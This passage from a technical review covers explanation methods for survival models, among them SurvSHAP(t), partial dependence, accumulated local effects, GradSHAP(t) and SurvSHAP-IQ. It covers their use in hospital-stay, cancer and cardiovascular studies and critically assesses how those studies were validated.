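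The best model they compared was a set of boosted trees, which adds together many small decision trees, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The table shows the C-index for this model and the Cox model, averaged over ten rounds of tenfold cross-validation, which tests each model on patients left out of its training data.

| Features | Cox model | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
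| Age and sex | 0.567 | 0.582 |
| Age, sex and image statistics | 0.639 | 0.649 |
| Age, sex and radiologists' features | 0.642 | 0.652 |
| All | 0.645 | 0.668 |

With all features, the boosted trees correctly ordered about two more of every hundred pairs of patients than the Cox model did. Their integrated Brier score was 0.117, against 0.127 for the Cox model. But a Cox model with only the radiologists' features reached 0.120, and boosted trees with only age and sex reached 0.126. Baniecki and colleagues found that the boosted trees with all features had a significantly higher C-index than the Cox model with the radiologists' features, but said the difference might be negligible in practice.

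For the explanations, they trained boosted trees on age, sex and the radiologists' features. The most important feature by global SurvSHAP(t) was whether the X-ray showed medical devices, such as tubes or the leads of a heart monitor. Fluid around the lungs, age and clouding of the lung tissue came next. In the partial dependence curves, visible devices raised the predicted probability of still being in hospital on day 20 by 0.25.

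They also explained the prediction for a 78-year-old man with clouded lung tissue. The clouding strongly influenced his curve, and so did the absence of devices, which lowered the predicted probability of a long stay. It was uncertain whether he also had fluid around the lungs, so they used predict_profile to compare the two cases. With fluid, the predicted probability of still being in hospital was up to 0.125 higher over the following 60 days.

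Baniecki and colleagues concluded that the model used devices as a proxy for the severity of a patient's condition. In 2023 they called this a potential bias, and in 2025 "an evident bias in data" that could pose an enormous risk in medical use. Their evidence shows that the model depends on devices, but not that this dependence is harmful. Patients with tubes and monitor leads are often sicker and stay longer, so the feature may be sensible for planning beds in the same hospital. It could mislead in a hospital that attaches monitors to everyone, or for a patient like the child in one of their example images, who has healthy lungs and visible devices. To find out, one would have to test the model in another hospital, or train it without this feature and compare the errors.

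The explained model was also trained on all 1,235 patients, so none were left to check whether the figure of 0.25 holds for new ones. The link between devices and longer stays probably doesn't come from overfitting, because it also appears in the much simpler Cox model. In that model, visible devices lower the rate of discharge by 47%, and this effect has the strongest statistical evidence of any of the radiologists' features. An ordinary table of Cox coefficients would therefore have been enough to discover the pattern. The survex package added the size of the effect in days and probabilities, and showed that the boosted trees relied on the pattern too.

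Part of the 0.25 may also come from the way the data record deaths. About a fifth of the stays were censored, some because the patient died. The model treats patients who died as if they might still have gone home later, so its curves overstate how many people are in hospital on day 20. If patients with devices die more often, the overstatement is larger for them.

The study did not test the explanations on doctors. Baniecki and colleagues left evaluating such a system in a hospital to future work. In 2025, they warned that plots with many curves may overload readers.

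### Eleven cancers

The 2025 version added 11 datasets, each with 25 features, from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection of tumour data. The features came from different kinds of measurement, and collecting all of them is expensive. Baniecki and colleagues used grouped permutation importance to see which kinds of measurement helped a random survival forest predict survival.

| Type of data | Cancers in which it was important |
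|---|---|
| Clinical, such as age and stage | Bladder, breast, head and neck, lung (adenocarcinoma), ovary, pancreas |
| Number of copies of genes | Lung (squamous cell), ovary |
| MicroRNA, short molecules that regulate genes | Kidney, brain (lower-grade glioma), lung (squamous cell) |
| RNA, a measure of gene activity | Kidney, skin (melanoma) |

Clinical features and microRNA had the most influence on average, and the rankings changed over time. In some cancers, a group had negative importance, so the forest would probably have done better without it.

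The table's entry for pancreatic cancer means little because the forest predicted survival poorly. Its integrated Brier score was 0.23, close to the 0.25 that a model gets by predicting 50% for everyone. Shuffling measures a feature's importance by how much accuracy the model loses, and this forest had almost none to lose. Clinical features ranked first only because the others were even less useful to it. The features may still matter for the disease, since a better model or more patients could reveal effects that this forest missed.

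Even a Brier score of 0.25 is a generous standard. If 80% of patients survive to a given time, predicting 80% for everyone scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 without using any features. A fair test would compare each forest with the overall survival curve for that cancer. Scores are also hard to compare across cancers because they depend on how deadly each cancer is.

Partial dependence gave a plausible result for lung adenocarcinoma: early-stage disease raised predicted survival, and the other clinical features had little effect. In kidney cancer, the forest predicted worse survival for patients with a normal white blood cell count. Baniecki and colleagues asked whether this came from a bias in the data or an undesirable relationship in the model, but did not investigate further.

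### Use in clinical research

Members of the Warsaw group also worked with pathologists. In 2022, Donizy, Krzyzinski and colleagues studied uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye. Many patients have no access to molecular tests, so the researchers looked for a cheaper way to predict survival from routine clinical data and the appearance of the tumour under a microscope. They used machine learning to identify important features in 164 patients whose affected eye had been removed, then tested the leading features on tumours from 80 others. They needed this second group to check whether the features predict survival in new patients, because explaining the original model cannot show that. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues reanalysed the melanoma model in 2026 to look for interactions between features.

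Other teams soon began using survex. Spytek and colleagues cite one group that used it to rank predictors of pancreatic cancer and another that used partial dependence to study how muscle and fat measurements from CT scans affect predicted survival. Two recent studies used more of the package.

Sarafidis, Sifakis and colleagues, most of them at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, trained a random survival forest on 1,997 patients with early breast cancer (*Development and validation of a machine learning clinicogenomic model*, 2026). The forest had only three inputs: a research version of a common 21-gene score for the risk of relapse, a measure of immune activity, and a clinical score based on age, tumour size, grade and lymph nodes. They tested the forest on three other datasets and compared it with the 21-gene score alone and with an average of the three standardised inputs. The table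 shows the C-index.

| Dataset | 21-gene score | Simple average | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.645 | 0.680 | 0.724 |
| GEO | 0.633 | 0.673 | 0.668 |
| Stockholm | 0.650 | 0.694 | 0.708 |
| SCAN-B | 0.724 | 0.752 | 0.778 |

The survex analysis suggested that the 21-gene score and the clinical score mattered most in the early years, while immune activity had a smaller but steadier effect. This alone is weak evidence that the hazard ratios change over time, but Sarafidis and colleagues also fitted Cox models and tested the proportional hazards assumption directly. They found violations for the gene scores and the clinical score but did not report one for immune activity. These results agree with the survex analysis and come from a different method, although both analyses used the training patients.

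The explanations were calculated only on the training data, where the forest's lead over the simple average was 0.044. On the three other datasets the lead was at most 0.026, and in one it disappeared. Some of what the forest learned therefore does not carry over to new patients, and the explanations cannot separate that part from the rest. Running survex on the other datasets would have been a simple check. A hospital may also not need the forest at all, since an average of three numbers does nearly as well and needs no explanation.

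In China, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SurvSHAP(t) into a tool for doctors, described in *Multimodal Data–Driven Explainable Prognostic Model for Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events Prediction*. They studied 4,459 patients from seven hospitals who had both unstable angina and a form of heart failure. After comparing 33 models, they built a public web calculator that predicts the risk of a heart attack, cardiac death or unplanned surgery on the coronary arteries within 40 months. One panel shows the risk and another uses SurvSHAP(t) to explain it. Their methods include no test of whether doctors understand the explanations or make better decisions with them.

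The model in the calculator had a C-index of 0.788 on patients from other regions of China. Wang and colleagues chose it because it scored highest on those same patients, so the figure is probably somewhat too high. The model is a boosted Cox model that assumes proportional hazards, so its SurvSHAP(t) curves can't reveal a feature that helps early and harms later.

The calculator's seven inputs also overlap. One is the level of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, and two others are calculated from it. The first is the ratio of triglycerides to HDL cholesterol, and the second combines triglycerides with blood sugar and body mass index. Partial dependence changes one input and holds the others fixed. If a patient's triglycerides doubled while the other two inputs stayed the same, her HDL cholesterol would also have to double and, at the same body mass index, her blood sugar would have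 to halve. The training data probably included no such patient, but the partial dependence curve includes the model's predictions for her.

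## Correlated features, interactions and neural networks, 2024 to 2026

Langbein and colleagues used a simulation in their 2024 review to show that partial dependence can mislead when features are correlated, even if none is calculated from another. Later papers from Bremen and Warsaw dealt with neural networks, for which SurvSHAP(t) is slow, and with interactions between features, which it does not show.

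### Partial dependence in two simulations

Partial dependence works well for the simulated treatment that helps early and harms later. The partial dependence curves crossed only in the forest, which revealed how it differed from the Cox model. Permutation importance missed this difference because it ranked the treatment first in both models at every time, and the Brier score missed it too.

The true survival curves cross about nine months after the treatment becomes harmful, and it is easy to mistake the crossing for the start of the harm. In Langbein and colleagues' formula, the treatment multiplies the hazard by exp(−2.5 + 5t), so it becomes harmful after half a year. The curves cross only at about 1.3 years, because the extra deaths must first cancel out the early advantage.

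In another simulation, partial dependence failed to show how strongly two features affected survival. Each of 3,000 patients had two almost equal features, x₁ and x₂, made by adding a little noise to the same random value. The hazard was proportional to exp(−4.5x₁ + 4.5x₂), so the features had strong and opposite effects. In a forest trained on these data, partial dependence showed predicted survival changing by less than 0.2 for either feature.

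To calculate partial dependence at x₁ = 2, the program sets x₁ to 2 for every patient, including those with x₂ = −1, a combination that no real patient in the data has. The true formula would give these invented patients a hazard close to zero, but a forest can only return averages over groups of real patients, in whom the two effects nearly cancel. The curve is therefore too flat. It accurately shows the forest's predictions for the invented patients, but those predictions are poor.

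Accumulated local effects avoid most of these invented patients:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of patients in each.
2. For the patients in one interval, predict survival with the feature at the interval's upper end and again at its lower end. Leave their other features unchanged.
3. Average the differences within the interval.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest.

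As a formula, with interval k running from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ and containing nₖ patients,

ALEₜ(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [S(t | xᵢ with the feature at zₖ) − S(t | xᵢ with the feature at zₖ₋₁)].

The outer sum covers the intervals up to v, and the inner sum covers the patients in interval k. Programs usually shift the finished curve so that its average is zero.

Patients with x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 also have x₂ near 1. Raising x₁ from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers their hazard by 59%, and the forest's training data include similar patients at both ends of this interval. In the simulation, the accumulated curves showed the strong effects of both features on survival, positive for x₁ and negative for x₂.

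However, a large accumulated effect does not mean that the feature is useful on its own. The curve adds many small steps into a large change in x₁ with x₂ held fixed, which does not occur in the data. A doctor who measured only x₁ would learn almost nothing about a patient's survival, because a high x₁ nearly always comes with an equally high x₂. The method also needs ordered feature values, so users must first choose an order for categories such as tumour type.

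SurvSHAP(t) shares the weakness of partial dependence, since it also inserts a patient's values into the records of other people.

### A breast cancer tutorial

The review includes a tutorial that mostly uses survex to analyze data on 686 breast cancer patients from a German study of the 1980s. A forest predicted the time to recurrence or death slightly better than a Cox model, with a C-index of 0.740 against 0.716. Both models relied most on the number of affected lymph nodes and the level of progesterone receptors. In both, hormonal therapy raised predicted recurrence-free survival by up to about 0.1. Before day 500, neither model did better than a single survival curve for everyone, so the importance of every feature was close to zero.

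Langbein and colleagues also used SurvLIME and SurvSHAP(t) to explain the forest's predictions for two patients, and the two methods mostly picked out different features. One patient was 80 years old, with 30 affected lymph nodes and no progesterone receptors, and SurvSHAP(t) attributed her poor prognosis to these three facts. The Cox curve that SurvLIME used to approximate the forest's curve for her was far from it, which is a good reason to disregard SurvLIME's explanation. Users can check the approximation for any patient by plotting both curves.

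### GradSHAP(t) for neural networks

GradSHAP(t), which Langbein, Koenen and Wright in Bremen proposed in *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models*, works with the slopes, or gradients, of the network's output. It draws a background patient x̃ and picks random points on the straight line from x̃ to the patient x. At each point, it calculates how steeply the predicted survival changes with each feature:

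φₜ(j) = average of (xⱼ − x̃ⱼ) · ∂S(t | x̃ + α(x − x̃)) / ∂xⱼ.

The average is over background patients and positions on the line, given by values of α between 0 and 1. Neural network software calculates the slopes for all features together, so the computation doesn't double with each added feature, as it does in exact SurvSHAP(t). The method needs a model with smooth predictions, which rules out forests because their predictions change in jumps and their slopes are zero almost everywhere.

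In tests on simulated data, GradSHAP(t) remained faster than SurvSHAP(t) as the researchers added features. Its local accuracy was similar to that of SurvSHAP(t) with 5, 25 or 50 points per line. Using more points improved the accuracy but took longer.

Two methods can agree on the total attribution and still divide it differently between features. For example, a model might predict x₁²x₂ for a patient with both features at 1, compared with a baseline patient with both at 0. The Shapley values are then 1/2 and 1/2, while the gradient method gives 2/3 and 1/3, however many points it uses. Both pairs add up to 1. The close agreement between the two methods' feature rankings is better evidence than a matching total, but the data for that test came from a Cox model without interactions, where such differences should be small.

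Another experiment used 10,000 simulated cases with a feature that raises survival at first and lowers it later. The table compares three networks.

| Network | C-index | Integrated Brier score | Changing effect visible in the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSurv | 0.860 | 0.060 | No |
| CoxTime | 0.850 | 0.058 | Yes |
| DeepHit | 0.805 | 0.095 | Yes |

DeepSurv assumes proportional hazards and cannot represent the change, yet it had the best C-index. DeepHit had the worst scores but learned the change.

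Gradients also make it practical to explain models that use images. In *Gradient-Based Feature Attribution for Survival Neural Networks*, Koenen and Langbein trained a DeepHit network on tissue images and four clinical and genetic features of brain tumour patients. For one 43-year-old man, a mutation known to have a favourable prognosis raised predicted survival, though less so at later times, while the image lowered it. The method also marked the cells responsible for the image's effect, but the paper doesn't report that pathologists checked these markings. Their R package, survinng, implements the methods.

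### Interactions in a model that has none

In 2024, Langbein and colleagues also adapted Friedman's H-statistic, a measure of interaction strength, to survival models. It compares the joint partial dependence of two features with the sum of their separate ones. A value of 0 means no interaction, and 1 means the features matter only in combination. In a simulation with a forest, the statistic was close to 1 for two features that interacted in the hazard and below 0.25 for two that did not. For a Cox model without interaction terms, it was close to 0, and the researchers attributed the small deviation from 0 to estimation error.

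Some of that remainder may have been real, because Langbein and colleagues proved in 2026 that even a plain Cox model has interactions on the survival scale. For two yes-or-no features that each double the hazard, the interaction is S(1,1) − S(1,0) − S(0,1) + S(0,0), which is zero if their effects on survival add up.

| Baseline cumulative hazard | Neither feature | One feature | Both features | Interaction |
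|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9048 | 0.8187 | 0.6703 | −0.062 |
| 1 | 0.3679 | 0.1353 | 0.0183 | +0.116 |

Early on, when the baseline cumulative hazard is 0.1, adding one feature to a patient with neither lowers the survival probability by 9 percentage points, and adding the other lowers it by another 15. Later, the first feature lowers it by 23 points and the second by only 12, because survival is already low with one feature. The interaction changes sign even though neither feature's effect on the hazard has changed.

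Suppose that two features each double the hazard at all times, and that each occurs in half of the background patients, independently of the other. For a patient with both, the SurvSHAP(t) contribution of each feature is −0.066 when the baseline cumulative hazard is 0.1, −0.073 when it is 1 and −0.007 when it is 3. Someone who read these changing contributions as a time-dependent effect would wrongly conclude that the features stop mattering.

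On the log-hazard scale, the interaction disappears and each feature's contribution is constant over time. A forest doesn't provide a usable log-hazard because its cumulative hazard rises in steps. But we can take the logarithm of the cumulative hazard, and in a Cox model the features' effects on that logarithm are also additive and constant over time. Explaining the log cumulative hazard alongside the survival curve would help distinguish effects that change over time from those that only appear to change because of the curve's shape.

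### Which effects really change over time

The 2026 paper, which Langbein and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, builds these results into a theory called SurvFD. It splits a prediction into an average, an effect for each feature, an effect for each pair, and so on:

F(t | x) = f₀(t) + Σ fⱼ(t | xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(t | xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The effect of a pair of features is the prediction averaged over all other features, minus the overall average and the two single-feature effects. The prediction F can be the survival function, the hazard or the log-hazard.

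If the features are independent, SurvFD correctly separates effects that change over time from constant ones on the log-hazard scale, both in models where the features' effects add up and in models built from features and their products. For models with products, this holds only if the model is written in terms of centred features, which have an average of zero. Otherwise, if age interacts with a treatment coded as 0 or 1, and the interaction grows over time, averaging over the treatment leaves an effect of age that also grows. The proof assumes centred features, which Langbein and colleagues present as a harmless simplification.

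In other models, an interaction that changes over time can make the single effects of its features appear to change too. The paper gives the example x₁² + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂²t, in which only the last term depends on time. Because the average of x₂² is 1, the single effect of x₁ is calculated as x₁² + t·x₁ − 1 and seems to vary with time. This distortion never reaches larger combinations that include the interacting features on the log-hazard scale, but it can spread to both smaller and larger combinations on the hazard and survival scales.

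When features are correlated, the result also depends on how the explanation averages over the remaining features. Marginal explanations, such as SurvSHAP(t) and partial dependence, use the values of those features from all patients. Conditional explanations use only values that are plausible given the fixed features. If the model does not use a feature that is correlated with an influential one, a marginal explanation assigns that feature no effect, while a conditional explanation generally assigns it some effect.

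Langbein and colleagues demonstrated this with a formula that ignores x₃, a feature that had a correlation of 0.9 with another feature whose effect changed over time. Only the conditional explanation gave x₃ an effect. They describe marginal explanations as "true to the model" and conditional ones as "true to the data". A marginal explanation is needed to find out whether a model uses a patient's postcode, while a conditional one shows what can be inferred from the postcode about the patient's prediction through other features.

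However, marginal explanations still depend on the data. In one of the paper's simulations, x₁ and x₃ interacted. For the same patient and the same formula, the contribution of x₁ to the log-hazard went from −0.53 to +0.33 when the correlation between the two features rose from 0 to 0.9. When the features are correlated, their product no longer averages zero, so the method moves a constant from the interaction into the single effects. A user could easily mistake this for a change in how the model uses x₁.

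### SurvSHAP-IQ

SurvSHAP-IQ estimates these effects for one patient. In the notation used for SurvSHAP(t), where eₜ(D) is the average prediction when the features in D are known, the interaction of features i and j is

φₜ(i, j) = Σ_D w(D) · [eₜ(D ∪ {i, j}) − eₜ(D ∪ {i}) − eₜ(D ∪ {j}) + eₜ(D)].

The sum covers every set D of the other features. Each set has weight w(D) = 1 / [(p − 1) · C(p − 2, |D|)], so the weights for each set size add up to the same total. The method then subtracts half of each interaction from the SurvSHAP(t) values of the two features involved.

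For the invented heart patient at year 5, SurvSHAP-IQ reports the joint effect of −0.10 separately instead of splitting it between treatment and heart function. If the user requests only pairs, the method distributes any interaction of three or more features among the pairs and single features.

Langbein and colleagues tested SurvSHAP-IQ in ten simulations with three features and 1,000 cases each. The hazard formulas ranged from a plain Cox model to curved effects with interactions that changed over time. SurvSHAP-IQ behaved as the theorems predict when applied to the true log-hazards. They also fitted a Cox model and boosted trees to each dataset. The boosted trees had a better C-index than the Cox model in the eight simulations with interactions or curved effects, and their explanation for the patient shown in the paper resembled the true one.

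The simulations provide weaker evidence for fitted models than for known formulas. The comparison with the true effects is visual and covers only one patient. The errors in local accuracy were below 0.015, but the values add up by construction. The fitted models were a Cox model and boosted trees trained with the Cox loss function. Both assume proportional hazards, so neither could learn the effects that change over time in six of the ten simulations. The experiments therefore don't show whether SurvSHAP-IQ can find a time-varying interaction that a model has learned from data.

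Exact calculation is practical for up to about ten features. In tests on four patient datasets, the most accurate approximation was a regression on sampled subsets of features, but it became unstable when the number of samples barely exceeded the number of effects to estimate. Ten features already have 55 effects, 10 individual and 45 pairwise.

### Interactions in patient data

Langbein and colleagues applied SurvSHAP-IQ to boosted trees trained on the Warsaw group's eye melanoma data and explained the predictions for 77 validation patients. A small tumour diameter and a low rate of cell division each raised predicted survival, but their interaction was negative. The researchers suggest that the two features are partly redundant in the model.

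The negative interaction may only reflect the survival scale. Another favourable feature adds little when a patient's predicted survival is already high. In the example with two features that double the hazard, removing both is the same as gaining two favourable features, and the early interaction is again −0.062. Running SurvSHAP-IQ on a Cox model of the same patients would show how much of the interaction arises without redundancy.

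For breast cancer, they trained a DeepHit network on tissue images and eight clinical features from 990 patients. It had a C-index of 0.74 on test patients. They explained one patient's predicted survival at 4.24 years, treating the six most influential image patches as separate features. Breast-conserving surgery and the absence of cancer in the lymph nodes reinforced each other. Patches interacted only with other patches, and clinical features only with other clinical features.

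That last result depends on how the program hides a feature. It replaced clinical values with those of other patients, but replaced image patches with others from the same patient. The explanation therefore compares a patch with the rest of the patient's own tissue, which probably looks similar, and could miss an interaction between the tumour's general appearance and, say, age.

The largest test involved 144 breast cancer patients and 76 features, 70 of them gene measurements. None of the 2,850 possible pairs ranked among the 76 most important effects in a forest, and the researchers took this as support for using a Cox model without interactions. But with so few patients, the forest may have been unable to learn the interactions. The researchers did not test the method on larger sets of features or on interactions of more than two. Their theorems also assume that features multiply a baseline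 hazard, which need not be true of forests or DeepHit.
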